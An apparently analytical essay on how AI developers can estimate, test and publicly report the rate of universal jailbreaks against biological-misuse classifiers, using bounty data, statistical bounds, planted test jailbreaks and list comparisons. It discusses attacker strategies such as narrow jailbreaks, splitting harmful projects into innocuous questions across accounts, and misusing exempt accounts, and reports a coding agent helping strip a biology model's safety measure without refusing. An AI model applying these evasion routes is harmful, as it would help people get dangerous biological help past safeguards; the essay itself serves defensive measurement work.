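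The number of attack hours is the hardest part to estimate before release. The illustrative figure of 1,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The 2025 contest attracted 3,700 hours in a week, or about 16,000 a month at that pace, but a contest with prizes and publicity isn't representative of ordinary use. A developer launching a new model could base a first estimate on logs from its previous one.

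### How much testing the promise requires

Testers often find no jailbreaks, which limits how high the true rate is likely to be but doesn't show that it is zero. If a model yielded one jailbreak per 1,000 hours of testing, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be about 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, testers who find no jailbreaks in T hours can be 95 percent confident that finding one takes at least T/3 hours on average.

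Anthropic's first study found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of testing. It is therefore good evidence that a success takes at least 1,000 hours on average. If attackers spend 1,000 hours a month, that is just enough to support a limit of one success a month. Supporting a limit of one a year at the same level of attack would take 36,000 hours of testing without a success. The prototype tested in the study also refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

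A developer can turn this into a rule for deciding when to release. At 1,000 attack hours a month, it needs 3,000 hours of testing if nobody succeeds, about 4,700 if one person does and about 6,300 if two do. At an illustrative $100 an hour, 3,000 hours cost $300,000, which a large developer can afford. The developer has to choose the number of hours beforehand, because otherwise it could stop whenever the results looked good. If it changes the safeguards after a success, it should start counting again because it has a new system.

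#### What the newer classifiers have shown

Cunningham and colleagues report results for four of Anthropic's systems. The oldest checks questions and answers separately. The next uses one classifier that reads each answer together with its question, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. The two-stage system saves money by running a cheap classifier first and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The production version's first check instead uses signals from inside the model itself.

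| System | Attempts | Jailbreaks for at least six of eight questions | Per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks for all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The pass mark was again half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. The production version has the best rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the evidence for that ranking is thin. If it were only as strong as the two-stage system, testers would have had about a 48 percent chance of finding no more than one jailbreak. If it were only as strong as the oldest system, the chance would have been about 12 percent. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the rewards along the way.

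The discovery times are even less reliable, because the time it takes to find a single jailbreak is mostly luck. The one jailbreak of the production version took 30 hours to find, while the one that got answers to all eight questions against the combined classifier took 100 hours. By that measure, the production version would look weaker, even though it is newer.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and none got all eight answers, so a full universal jailbreak probably takes at least 580 hours. At 1,000 attack hours a month, there could be up to 1.7 a month, so the test is too small to support a promise of fewer than one. The sample target would be harder to meet because it counts a method that unlocks 30 of 40 questions, or 75 percent. The one jailbreak the testers found got six of eight answers, also 75 percent, so it might count. If it did, the best estimate would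 be 0.6 a month, and the 95 percent range would reach 3.2.

Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The table shows none for that system, so a developer that published only its bounty results would have reported no universal jailbreaks.

### Expert attackers

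The best public evidence on expert attackers comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a new method on the later one. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and says the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

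The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates from December, so its results don't cover Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. They show fast progress, but only where companies worked for it. In a talk, Xander Davies of the institute said that one model took about five hours to break for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful topics, and that among recent models from different companies, some took 30 minutes and others five hours (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). The institute found almost no link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, so a developer can't rely on greater capability to make a model safer.

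Davies rightly calls the time to attack a "pretty rough metric", because the seven-hour figure comes from one search by one team. If the chance of success was constant over time, that team's true average could be from about two hours to almost 280. The institute also expects a novice to need far longer.

Even so, a figure of seven hours changes the monthly estimate a lot. Suppose attackers spend 1,000 hours a month on a model, with 990 coming from people like the contestants, who need 925 hours per jailbreak, and ten from experts, who need seven. The first group would find 1.1 jailbreaks a month and the experts 1.4. A developer that measured only the first group would expect to narrowly miss a target of one a month, but the real rate would be 2.5. It should therefore test skilled attackers separately and estimate how many of them will work on its model.

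### What a jailbreak costs in dollars

In its July 2026 test, FAR.AI estimated the cost, in dollars, of finding one universal jailbreak. A program chose 1,000 combinations of known techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. FAR.AI based its estimate on the random attacks.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
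|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, so an attacker who did might do better.

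These prices are for jailbreaks that work in at least one of five domains, which may not include biology. The technical report counts any such jailbreak as universal, and most of the random ones worked in only one domain. It therefore doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". None of the 385 expert attacks was universal for biology. Grok 4.5 is clearly easy to break in general, but breaking its biological safeguards may cost much more than $58. The missed successes in biology make it hard to say how much more.

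The $14,000 is a lower limit because no attempt succeeded. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model assumes that novices have up to $30,000, so some could afford that much searching. But the limit assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, which a novice would have to build or replace.

A test of 1,000 randomly chosen attack combinations can find no successful jailbreaks even when many exist. With a perfect grader, that result would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of possible combinations work. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so about 300,000 could still work.

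FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and use its responses to improve the next attempt. These attacks cost more to run, but Timm and colleagues say they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that these models resist cheap, well-known methods. To promise resistance to all new jailbreaks, the developer would need to test adaptive attacks too.

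### When machines do the searching

Anthropic now has its own adaptive attacker, or something close to one. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks automatically at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. *Previous goals* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal in October. Within 48 hours, the system matched or beat the best submissions to bounties that Anthropic ran between 20 April and 11 September.

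Such speed undermines estimates in human hours. The testers of the production classifiers needed 1,736 hours to make 198,000 attempts. A program making ten attempts a second, a modest speed assumed for illustration, would make as many in five and a half hours. If it found a new universal jailbreak every 48 hours, one copy running for a month would find 15. It would probably find fewer in practice, because later runs would often rediscover the same weakness.

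An outsider would also have a harder time than Anthropic. Thousands of blocked requests from one account would attract attention, and the developer could ban the account. The attacker would then need many accounts or have to work slowly. The time a jailbreak takes therefore depends more on how many attempts an account gets before a ban and how much each new account costs than on human patience. Developers should record both, along with the computing cost of the search, and run their automated attacks with and without bans.

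Few developers could organise 3,000 hours of human testing for every new generation of classifiers, but they could run a two-day automated attack before each update. Automated testing shouldn't replace people entirely. Anthropic's system produced better attacks than the best human submissions, but it may not have found every weakness that people found. A sensible schedule would be an automated test before every change to the safeguards and a full human test before each major release, with some of the human testers free to use their own automated tools.

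## Counting jailbreaks after release

Once a model is public, its developer can count real jailbreaks instead of forecasting them. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since switching on its bioweapon classifiers in May 2025. That fits its forecast of at most one exposed day in every five to ten. Zero jailbreaks in nine months seems to strongly support a promise of fewer than one a month only if Anthropic would have noticed most public jailbreaks and many people were trying to find them.

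Anthropic learned of other jailbreaks from bounty hunters and outside red-teamers. It didn't publish how many, but it admitted that fixing them took longer than it had hoped. The sample target counts private jailbreaks and limits how long each goes unfixed, so outsiders couldn't use this record to check whether the target was met.

### Where the counts come from

Bounty reports are the easiest to count, because each comes with a method that the developer can test. Anthropic says its programme has averaged more than 100 active hunters a month since May 2025. The hunters use a special free version of the model and work on eight fixed questions, so their reports show what skilled people can do to the safeguards, not what attackers are doing. The bounty also misses jailbreaks found by people who would rather use or sell them than report them.

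Offline monitoring is the only source that covers ordinary users who don't disclose the jailbreaks they find. In 2025 Anthropic suggested it could use monitoring to "measure the rate of jailbreak discovery", which a monthly target requires. By February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" monitoring because it hadn't found it "actionable enough to prioritize". That may make sense for a team that mainly fixes jailbreaks, since a flagged conversation probably takes more work to interpret than a bounty report. But de-emphasizing monitoring leaves most private jailbreaks uncounted. Anthropic later listed offline monitoring among Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but how much it monitors for biology remains unclear.

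By February, the threat intelligence firms that Anthropic hires had found no universal jailbreak in private forums, but the company conceded that it was hard to tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the right places. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. These are selected case studies, so readers cannot calculate a monthly rate from them. Some misuse also requires no jailbreak.

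Public posts take little effort to search, but a developer has to test each claimed jailbreak against its own definition, since the claim may be exaggerated or the method may work only on another model. Posts also miss whatever people share in closed groups and most jailbreaks found through bounties. Anthropic forbids bounty hunters to disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it, so a lack of public jailbreaks is partly a result of that rule.

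### What a clean record can support

Suppose jailbreaks arrive independently at a steady average rate of λ a month. The number in T months then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is exp(−λT). If the true rate is one a month, the chance of seeing none is 37 percent after one month, 14 percent after two and 5 percent after three.

The 95 percent upper bound is the jailbreak rate at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing as few jailbreaks as were observed. If there were none in time T, solving exp(−λT) = 0.05 for the rate λ gives about 3/T. A developer that detects every jailbreak therefore needs about three months without one to support a claim of "fewer than one a month".

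Doctors have long used the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) advised surgeons that a complication they had never seen in n operations could still have a risk as high as 3/n. Bland explains in *Detecting a single event* that the best estimate after no events is zero, but that this estimate needs a range around it.

One jailbreak raises the bound to 4.74/T, so the developer needs almost five months. Two raise it to 6.30/T and three to 7.75/T.

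A developer with good safeguards will often fail this test. If its true rate is one jailbreak every two months, it has only a 22 percent chance of three clean months in a row. A developer with worse safeguards can pass by choosing which three months to count. At a true rate of one jailbreak a month, the chance of three clean calendar months in a row at some point in a year is about 31 percent. The developer should therefore set the period in advance. It should also exclude any days when nobody could use the model, such as the more than two weeks Fable 5 spent offline.

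Keeping a promise about the count is easier than proving that the underlying rate is low. Under the sample target, a developer may have up to eleven jailbreaks in twelve months. With eleven, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate would be 1.5 a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one a month, the developer could have at most six.

### The detection share

These bounds assume that the developer finds out about every jailbreak. If it detects each one with probability d, the bound after a clean record rises to 3/(dT). The table shows how many clean months the developer needs to support a claim of "fewer than one a month".

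| Jailbreaks detected | All real ones detected | Half detected | A tenth detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1 | 4.7 months | 9.5 months | 47 months |
| 2 | 6.3 months | 12.6 months | 63 months |
| 3 | 7.8 months | 15.5 months | 78 months |

Anthropic went nine months without a known public jailbreak, which supports a rate below one a month if the company notices at least a third of public jailbreaks. That seems likely, since a web search would find them. The company probably notices a much smaller share of private jailbreaks. If it detected one in ten, nine months without a known private jailbreak would still be consistent with a rate of 3.3 a month.

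### Planting test jailbreaks

A developer can measure its detection share by planting jailbreaks in live traffic. Testers open ordinary accounts, use a working jailbreak and otherwise behave like customers. The monitoring staff don't know which accounts are tests. After a fixed period, such as 30 days, the developer checks how many of the planted jailbreaks its staff found.

Suppose they find 14 of 20. The estimated detection share is 70 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 46 to 88 percent. At 70 percent, the developer needs 4.3 clean months, but at the low end of the range it needs about 6.5 months. Planting 200 and finding 140 would narrow the range to about 63 to 76 percent.

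The result is useful only if the planted jailbreaks resemble the ones attackers use. A monitor will probably do well on methods from its training, so the developer should plant new ones, which an automated red-teaming system could supply. The test also covers only monitoring. Bounty reports and threat intelligence will catch some jailbreaks that monitors miss, so applying the 70 percent to the whole count is somewhat cautious for jailbreaks that people use on ordinary accounts.

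Anthropic has done something close to this. In 2025 it planned to run its monitoring classifiers on traffic from its bounty programme to see how well they identified people who had got past the defences. Testing the classifiers was still a stated aim of the programme in March 2026. But bounty hunters use a separate version of the model and ask known questions, which makes them easier to spot than an attacker among millions of customers. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what share of the successful bounty hunters the classifiers detected.

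#### Eleven months that no monitor recorded

A developer should plant tests in every channel through which people can reach the model, including ones it considers safe. Anthropic found a serious gap in one of these in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), its blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations.

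Any count for those months would have shown zero from these platforms, whatever the contractors did. Planting a single harmful request could have revealed the problem, because the request would have received an answer and nobody would have noticed. Anthropic's February report covered a period when the gap was still open and did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. In August, the company revised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low".

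Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from other users. Staff read all 62 and 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring, but the search also has a detection share, which the red-teaming conversations could help to measure. If Anthropic knows how many of them contained harmful requests, it could use the share that Sonnet 5 flagged to estimate how many others the model missed. The company concluded that other, similar gaps had become more likely.

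### Comparing two lists

A developer can also estimate how many jailbreaks it has missed by comparing two independent lists of them. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, then check how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

Suppose monitoring finds six jailbreaks in a year and bounty hunters find four, three of which are also on the monitoring list. Monitoring found three of the hunters' four, so its detection share is about 75 percent. If it also found 75 percent of all jailbreaks, there were eight in total:

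6 × 4 ÷ 3 = 8

The two lists together contain seven different jailbreaks, so the estimate is that one escaped both.

With numbers this small, one match makes a big difference. If only two jailbreaks had been on both lists, the estimate would have been 12. Even with three matches, a total of 21 is consistent with the data at the 95 percent level. The estimate also depends on how the developer judges whether two methods exploit the same weakness and so count as a match.

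The lists are also unlikely to be independent. If some jailbreaks are easy for everyone to find, they will appear on both lists, and the estimate will be too low. Other links between the lists make it too high. Bounty hunters who obey Anthropic's confidentiality rules won't post their finds, so comparing bounty reports with public posts would show too few matches. Fixing a reported jailbreak quickly has a similar effect, because monitoring can't catch people using a jailbreak that no longer works.

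Neither planted tests nor list comparisons can account for attackers whom no source can detect. Testers imitate only the attackers they can imagine, and a list comparison works only if every jailbreak has some chance of appearing on each list. If five more people each had a private jailbreak that no source could detect, the lists would not change, so the estimate would still be eight when the true total was 13.

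### When the rate keeps changing

The Poisson model assumes a steady rate of jailbreaks, but developers keep changing the safeguards. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic ran bounties on three generations of production classifiers. If each was in use for a third of that time, or about seven weeks, none was in use long enough to record three months without a jailbreak, even with perfect detection.

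A developer could combine the records of successive generations of classifiers, but a new generation may be weaker than the last. Anthropic says it has repeatedly changed its classifiers, both to reduce costs and to make them more robust. For significant changes, it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying the new system.

Such tests can make up for a short live record. If attackers again spend 1,000 hours a month on the released model, 3,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak count as three months of live use without one. After six weeks of live use without a jailbreak, the developer would have 4.5 months of evidence and an upper bound of 0.67 jailbreaks a month. This works only if the testers are as good as the attackers and the estimate of 1,000 hours is about right.

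Statisticians do this more formally with a prior, a starting estimate that they revise with new data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that priors based on real information are especially valuable when no events have happened. Supposedly neutral priors can lead to different conclusions. After three months with no jailbreaks found, for example, two common neutral priors give upper bounds of 1.0 and 0.64 jailbreaks a month. A developer with a limit of 0.8 would pass or fail depending on which prior it chose.

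Winkler and colleagues also warn that a deliberately cautious bound may backfire. Suppose an old classifier had six jailbreaks in twelve months, and its replacement has had none in two. The upper bounds are 0.99 jailbreaks a month for the old classifier and 1.5 for the new one. A developer that compared only these bounds would go back to the old classifier, although nothing suggests that the new one is worse. Developers should publish their best estimate alongside the bound, and choose any prior before seeing the data.

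#### Jailbreaks that come in clusters

Jailbreaks also don't arrive independently. Anthropic found that many exploit overlapping weaknesses, so one new idea can lead to several jailbreaks within days. Suppose they arrive in groups of four, with one group every four months on average. The average rate is still one a month, but the chance of three months without a jailbreak is 47 percent, compared with 5 percent if they arrived independently. The developer would need twelve clean months instead of three to reach the same confidence.

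The sample target counts methods that share a weakness as one jailbreak, which removes some of this problem. A developer can check for remaining bursts by comparing the variance of its monthly counts with their average, because the two are about equal in a Poisson process. If a year's counts were 0, 0, 0, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0, the average would be one and the variance about 4.5, so the simple bounds would be far too optimistic.

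### How hard people tried

A month without jailbreaks may mean that the safeguards are strong or that hardly anyone attacked them. Readers can tell the difference only if the developer publishes some measure of attackers' effort along with the count.

Suppose bounty hunters spend 200 hours a month on a model and find no jailbreaks for three months. Those 600 hours support a claim that a jailbreak takes at least 200 hours to find on average. Outside attackers who spend 1,000 hours a month could then still find up to five a month. If the hunters had spent 2,000 hours a month and found nothing, the result would have supported a limit of one jailbreak every two months for the same attackers.

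Changes in the reward can also affect effort. Anthropic gave its maximum bounty as $45,000 in February 2026 and as $35,000 in the programme's terms the next month. If that was a cut, some hunters may have moved to other work, and the number of reports could have fallen without the model becoming harder to break.

The number of active jailbreak hunters is a useful start, but it doesn't show how long each one worked, so the developer should also report hours, attempts and automated runs. The number of blocked requests from ordinary users is harder to interpret, because it also rises when a classifier becomes stricter and blocks more biologists with legitimate requests.

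### Customers whose data the developer doesn't keep

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that offering this to everyone would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse.

The developer can still check each exchange as it happens, but it can't review it later. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so the company has to store data to connect them. Some cases involve credentials stolen from business customers, so an attacker can get into an account without stored records even if the developer vets its customers well.

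Suppose 20 percent of jailbreaks happen on accounts without records, and monitoring catches 70 percent of the rest. Monitoring then catches 56 percent of all jailbreaks, and the developer needs 5.4 months without a detected jailbreak, instead of the 4.3 it would need if every account had records. If attackers seek out accounts without records and half of all jailbreaks happen there, monitoring catches only 35 percent and the developer needs 8.6 months.

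Policies on storing prompts and answers changed several times in 2026. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began storing them for at least 30 days. It ruled out zero retention for the models covered by this policy wherever they were available, but let eligible customers keep it for earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI began testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic then dropped its 30-day requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 after business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

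A safety signal could let a developer count suspicious accounts without reading customers' data. But if the developer keeps only the signal, it can't later run a better classifier over old conversations to find jailbreaks that the system missed. Anthropic could review eleven months of contractor chats only because it still had the transcripts.

Storing records for only 30 days also limits how well a developer can count exposed days. If it learns of a jailbreak 45 days after someone first used it, the records from the first 15 days are gone. The developer can show that the jailbreak broke the sample target's ten-day limit, but not how many days to add to the yearly total. Keeping records for longer would help, but it would create real problems for customers who handle medical or other confidential data. A developer that chooses not to do so should at least publish the share of use that it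 can't examine afterwards.

### A sample monthly report

A monthly report should not describe how a jailbreak works or reveal that one is still open. Publishing each report a month late should give the developer time to close every jailbreak in it first. The numbers below are illustrative, and the limits come from the sample target.

| | June | Last twelve months | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New successful jailbreaks | 1 | 5 | fewer than 12 a year |
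| Days with a jailbreak open or classifiers down | 4 | 19 | 36 a year |
| Longest time one stayed open | 4 days | 8 days | 10 days |
| Near misses (20 to 29 of 40 questions) | 2 | 13 | none |
| Active bounty hunters | 110 | 104 on average | none |
| Hours of testing by hunters and staff | 2,400 | 27,900 | no reduction |
| Automated attacks of 48 hours each | 3 | 31 | none |
| Planted jailbreaks caught | 1 of 2 | 14 of 20 | none |
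| Share of use without stored records | 18% | 15% | none |

> We were within all our limits in June. A bounty hunter found the month's one successful jailbreak, and we closed it after four days. The outside panel agreed that the two near misses did not meet the definition. We planted test jailbreaks in every type of account, including those without stored records, and caught about 70 percent of them over the year (95 percent range 46 to 88). We therefore estimate that people found about seven jailbreaks in twelve months, or 0.6 a month. The true rate could be as high as 1.3 a month, or 1.9 if we catch only 46 percent. We have kept our promise about the count, but we can't yet show that the true rate is below one a month. We replaced our classifiers on 11 June, so only the last 20 days of this record apply to the current system. Testers spent 3,100 hours on the new classifiers before release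 and found no successful jailbreak. Our estimates do not include attackers whom none of our sources could detect.

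## Attackers who do not behave like testers

The sample report ends by excluding attackers whom no source could detect. One such person could get help for months while every figure stayed within its limits. Testers and bounty hunters try to get the model to answer a whole list of questions and tell the developer when they succeed, whereas an attacker may need only one answer, will keep quiet about it, and can switch to another company's model.

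### Ten hours or forty

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the company's rewritten policy and credited the old one with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed that this had achieved much. He believed that someone could jailbreak basically any model with roughly ten hours of effort. Since a weapons project takes far longer, he thought jailbreaking was at most a minor inconvenience for anyone serious. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question and might be wrong.

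Habryka meant jailbreaks for single questions, which he thought were the relevant comparison. He acknowledged that nobody had published a universal jailbreak that was easy to develop.

The best-supported reply was that his example involved a chemical weapon, while Anthropic's 2025 filters covered only biological ones. A member of the team that had publicised the example agreed and said they had missed a footnote in Anthropic's announcement. This means there is no evidence that the ten-hour figure applies to biology, but it doesn't show that biology is much harder.

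The same person said that the team later got past the biological filters too, using a general method that took about 40 person-hours, and that a patch followed their report. This is a first-hand account, but the comment included few details that others could check. It supports Habryka more than it first appears to, because 40 hours is under 3 percent of the time for someone who puts 1,500 hours into a project, though it is 40 percent for someone who gives up after 100. The patch matters more than the difference between ten and forty hours, because it forces an attacker to start searching again.

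Another commenter argued that the failed attempts needed to find even a single-question jailbreak would expose the attacker to monitoring. Testers of Anthropic's newer classifiers made about 114 attempts an hour. At that rate, an attacker would make about 1,140 attempts in ten hours. If the developer banned an account after 500 suspicious attempts on average, the attacker would lose two accounts and finish on a third. Losing two accounts is a small nuisance if anyone can open one with an email address, but a serious obstacle if each requires proof of identity. The argument is sensible, but neither side offered data on how quickly developers ban accounts.

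### Recognising a correct answer

The remaining reply was that someone who doesn't already know the right answer may not be able to pick it out from several wrong ones. An attacker wouldn't have the grader that told the contest winners when an answer was good enough.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several leading AI models. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet, though the experts had no more than half an hour per question.

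However, when novices with AI said they were completely confident, they scored only about 45 percent on average, and most had tried to verify what the models told them. This supports the reply, at least for hard questions. But a wrong answer usually wastes an attacker's time and materials rather than ending the project, and people can learn from failed experiments. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group's confidence in the models' helpfulness fell between the second and eighth weeks. Participants who used AI more didn't perform better.

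Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers might deter attackers better than refusals, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere. That would be a bad policy for a public model. If a guard wrongly flags 1,000 honest biology requests for every dangerous one, as in the earlier illustration, nearly all the false answers would go to honest users.

#### The 89 percent figure

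The claim that about 89 percent of novices had no difficulty with AI safeguards comes from the same study. Its abstract says that 89.6 percent "reported little difficulty" in getting information relevant to misuse. The results section says more cautiously that they gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". The researchers used language models and text searches to analyse mostly free-text responses, so a participant who never mentioned safeguards would apparently count towards the 89.6 percent.

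It is also unclear how many people the figure covers. This and the other percentages reported with it fit a group of 77, but the study describes only 57 participants, some of whom had no access to AI.

The participants were answering benchmark questions on subjects such as virology and molecular biology, not asking how to build weapons, and the makers of one benchmark had deliberately left out clearly hazardous material. Participants used models including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4, the first Anthropic model with the stricter biological safeguards, became available halfway through, and only 11 percent of participants used it.

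The study is therefore good evidence that novices could get a lot of advanced biology from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about how well classifier guards stop weapons requests, especially the guards of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

### A jailbreak for one question

Habryka's main point is that if an attacker is stuck on a single step, developers should measure how long it takes to get the model's help with that step, not with a list of forty questions. This doesn't depend on his ten-hour figure. In the table, each narrow jailbreak takes ten hours to find, and a universal one takes 100 hours plus three hours to adapt it to each question. The three-hour figure comes from the fastest winner's time on the last contest question, and the other figures are illustrative.

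| Blocked questions the attacker needs answered | Hours with narrow jailbreaks | Hours with a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 103 |
| 5 | 50 | 115 |
| 14 | 140 | 142 |
| 40 | 400 | 220 |

An attacker who needs fewer than about fifteen blocked answers would do better to look for narrow jailbreaks than a universal one. Narrow jailbreaks also seem to be much more common, since about 85 times as many people passed the first question in Anthropic's 2025 contest as passed all eight. That ratio may exaggerate the difference, because it comes from older classifiers and chemical questions, and many people probably stopped for lack of time.

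One argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is that novices can copy a shared one, whereas a narrow jailbreak written by someone else will rarely fit the question they need answered. This argument is much weaker for a group with its own skilled jailbreaker, as one of Habryka's critics conceded. Anthropic says its protection is lower against threats that need only a little guidance, though it considers them less likely.

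The sample target has this gap too. A method that unlocked the five essential questions and nothing else wouldn't count, although it might be all an attacker needed. The developer could close it with a second limit on methods that unlock any essential question. It could also publish the shortest time a skilled tester took to unlock one, without revealing which.

### Private jailbreaks

Anthropic argues that private jailbreaks are less worrying because bounty hunters and others would probably find the same method soon. How soon depends on how many weaknesses the system has. Suppose it has 20, an attacker privately knows one, and hunters find and report one at random each month. After two months, the attacker's jailbreak has a 90 percent chance of still working. With only three weaknesses, the chance would be 33 percent. The argument is therefore strongest for a system that is already close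 to secure.

Patches can help more than this suggests, because retraining on one attack often stops others. If each fix closed five of the 20 weaknesses, the private jailbreak would have only a 50 percent chance of still working after two months. A developer can test for this by keeping some known jailbreaks out of its training data and checking whether later patches stop them.

Davies (2025), in *Safeguards in 2025+*, said it would probably be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever, and more practical to make lasting access harder by finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly. Private jailbreaks are the hardest case for this strategy, because a developer can't deliberately fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. One person could have access all year while the public has no working jailbreak.

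#### What silence is worth

A bounty is supposed to make reporting a jailbreak more attractive than keeping or selling it. Anthropic calculated that its top reward of $26,000 came to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. A novice with $30,000, the limit in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, could have outbid Anthropic in 2025 by offering $600 an hour, but this would have used up the project's whole budget. The current maximum of $35,000, or $700 an hour, exceeds that budget, though a wealthy group could still match it.

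A seller can also sell the same method several times. Five buyers at $10,000 each would bring in $50,000, or $1,000 an hour. But any of the five could report the jailbreak to Anthropic and make up to $25,000 in profit, if Anthropic had accepted them into its programme and considered the method new. A large bounty therefore makes it risky to sell a jailbreak cheaply to many people, but it does much less to prevent a private sale to one trusted buyer.

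Bounty hunters earn money only if they find something, so a buyer who paid for the search whether or not it succeeded could attract someone for much less than $26,000.

Anthropic searches for jailbreaks on sale, but it cannot learn the price of an unadvertised one this way. It has also shifted reward money from narrow jailbreaks to universal ones, which gives people less reason to report a method that gets a model to answer only one important question.

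### Getting help without a jailbreak

Some questions that could help an attacker look harmless. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of someone asking how human antibodies recognise viruses. Whether it is safe to answer depends on who is asking and why, and a guard that sees only the text has neither piece of information.

Suppose an attacker splits a project into 40 such questions, and the guard has a 2 percent chance of stopping each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 45 percent chance of getting all 40 answers. A monitor that looked at the questions together might detect the pattern, but an attacker could spread the questions over several accounts or companies.

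There is some evidence that current safeguards struggle to detect hidden purposes. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than test questions with a concealed risk. LatchBio used its own benchmark and couldn't tell which of each company's safeguards had caused a refusal. Still, the result suggests that stricter filters may block more honest work without stopping a careful attacker.

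Requests for help with software can look harmless too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person without biology expertise who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to undo a safety measure in an openly available biology model. The work took one weekend, and Claude Code never refused. A count of jailbreaks would not have included this case, because there was no refusal to get around.

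A developer could measure this gap by giving testers a complete project and forbidding them to use jailbreaks. Specialists would grade the testers' final plans against those of people who had only the internet. This would cost more than testing prompts one at a time, but it would show how much the answers help when combined.

#### Stolen and misused exemptions

An attacker with a vetted biologist's account may not need a jailbreak either. Suppose 2,000 accounts have looser safeguards, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone steals or misuses it. The developer should expect two such cases a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86 percent. If it tightened the filters on its public model and twice as many biologists got exemptions as a result, it should expect four. So a developer could lower its jailbreak count while creating more ways around its safeguards.

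The developer should publish the number of exempt accounts and how long each known misuse lasted. It could also leak a few decoy access keys and measure how quickly its staff notice attempts to use them. The decoys would open a monitored system that gives no dangerous help.

### What people reportedly got from ChatGPT

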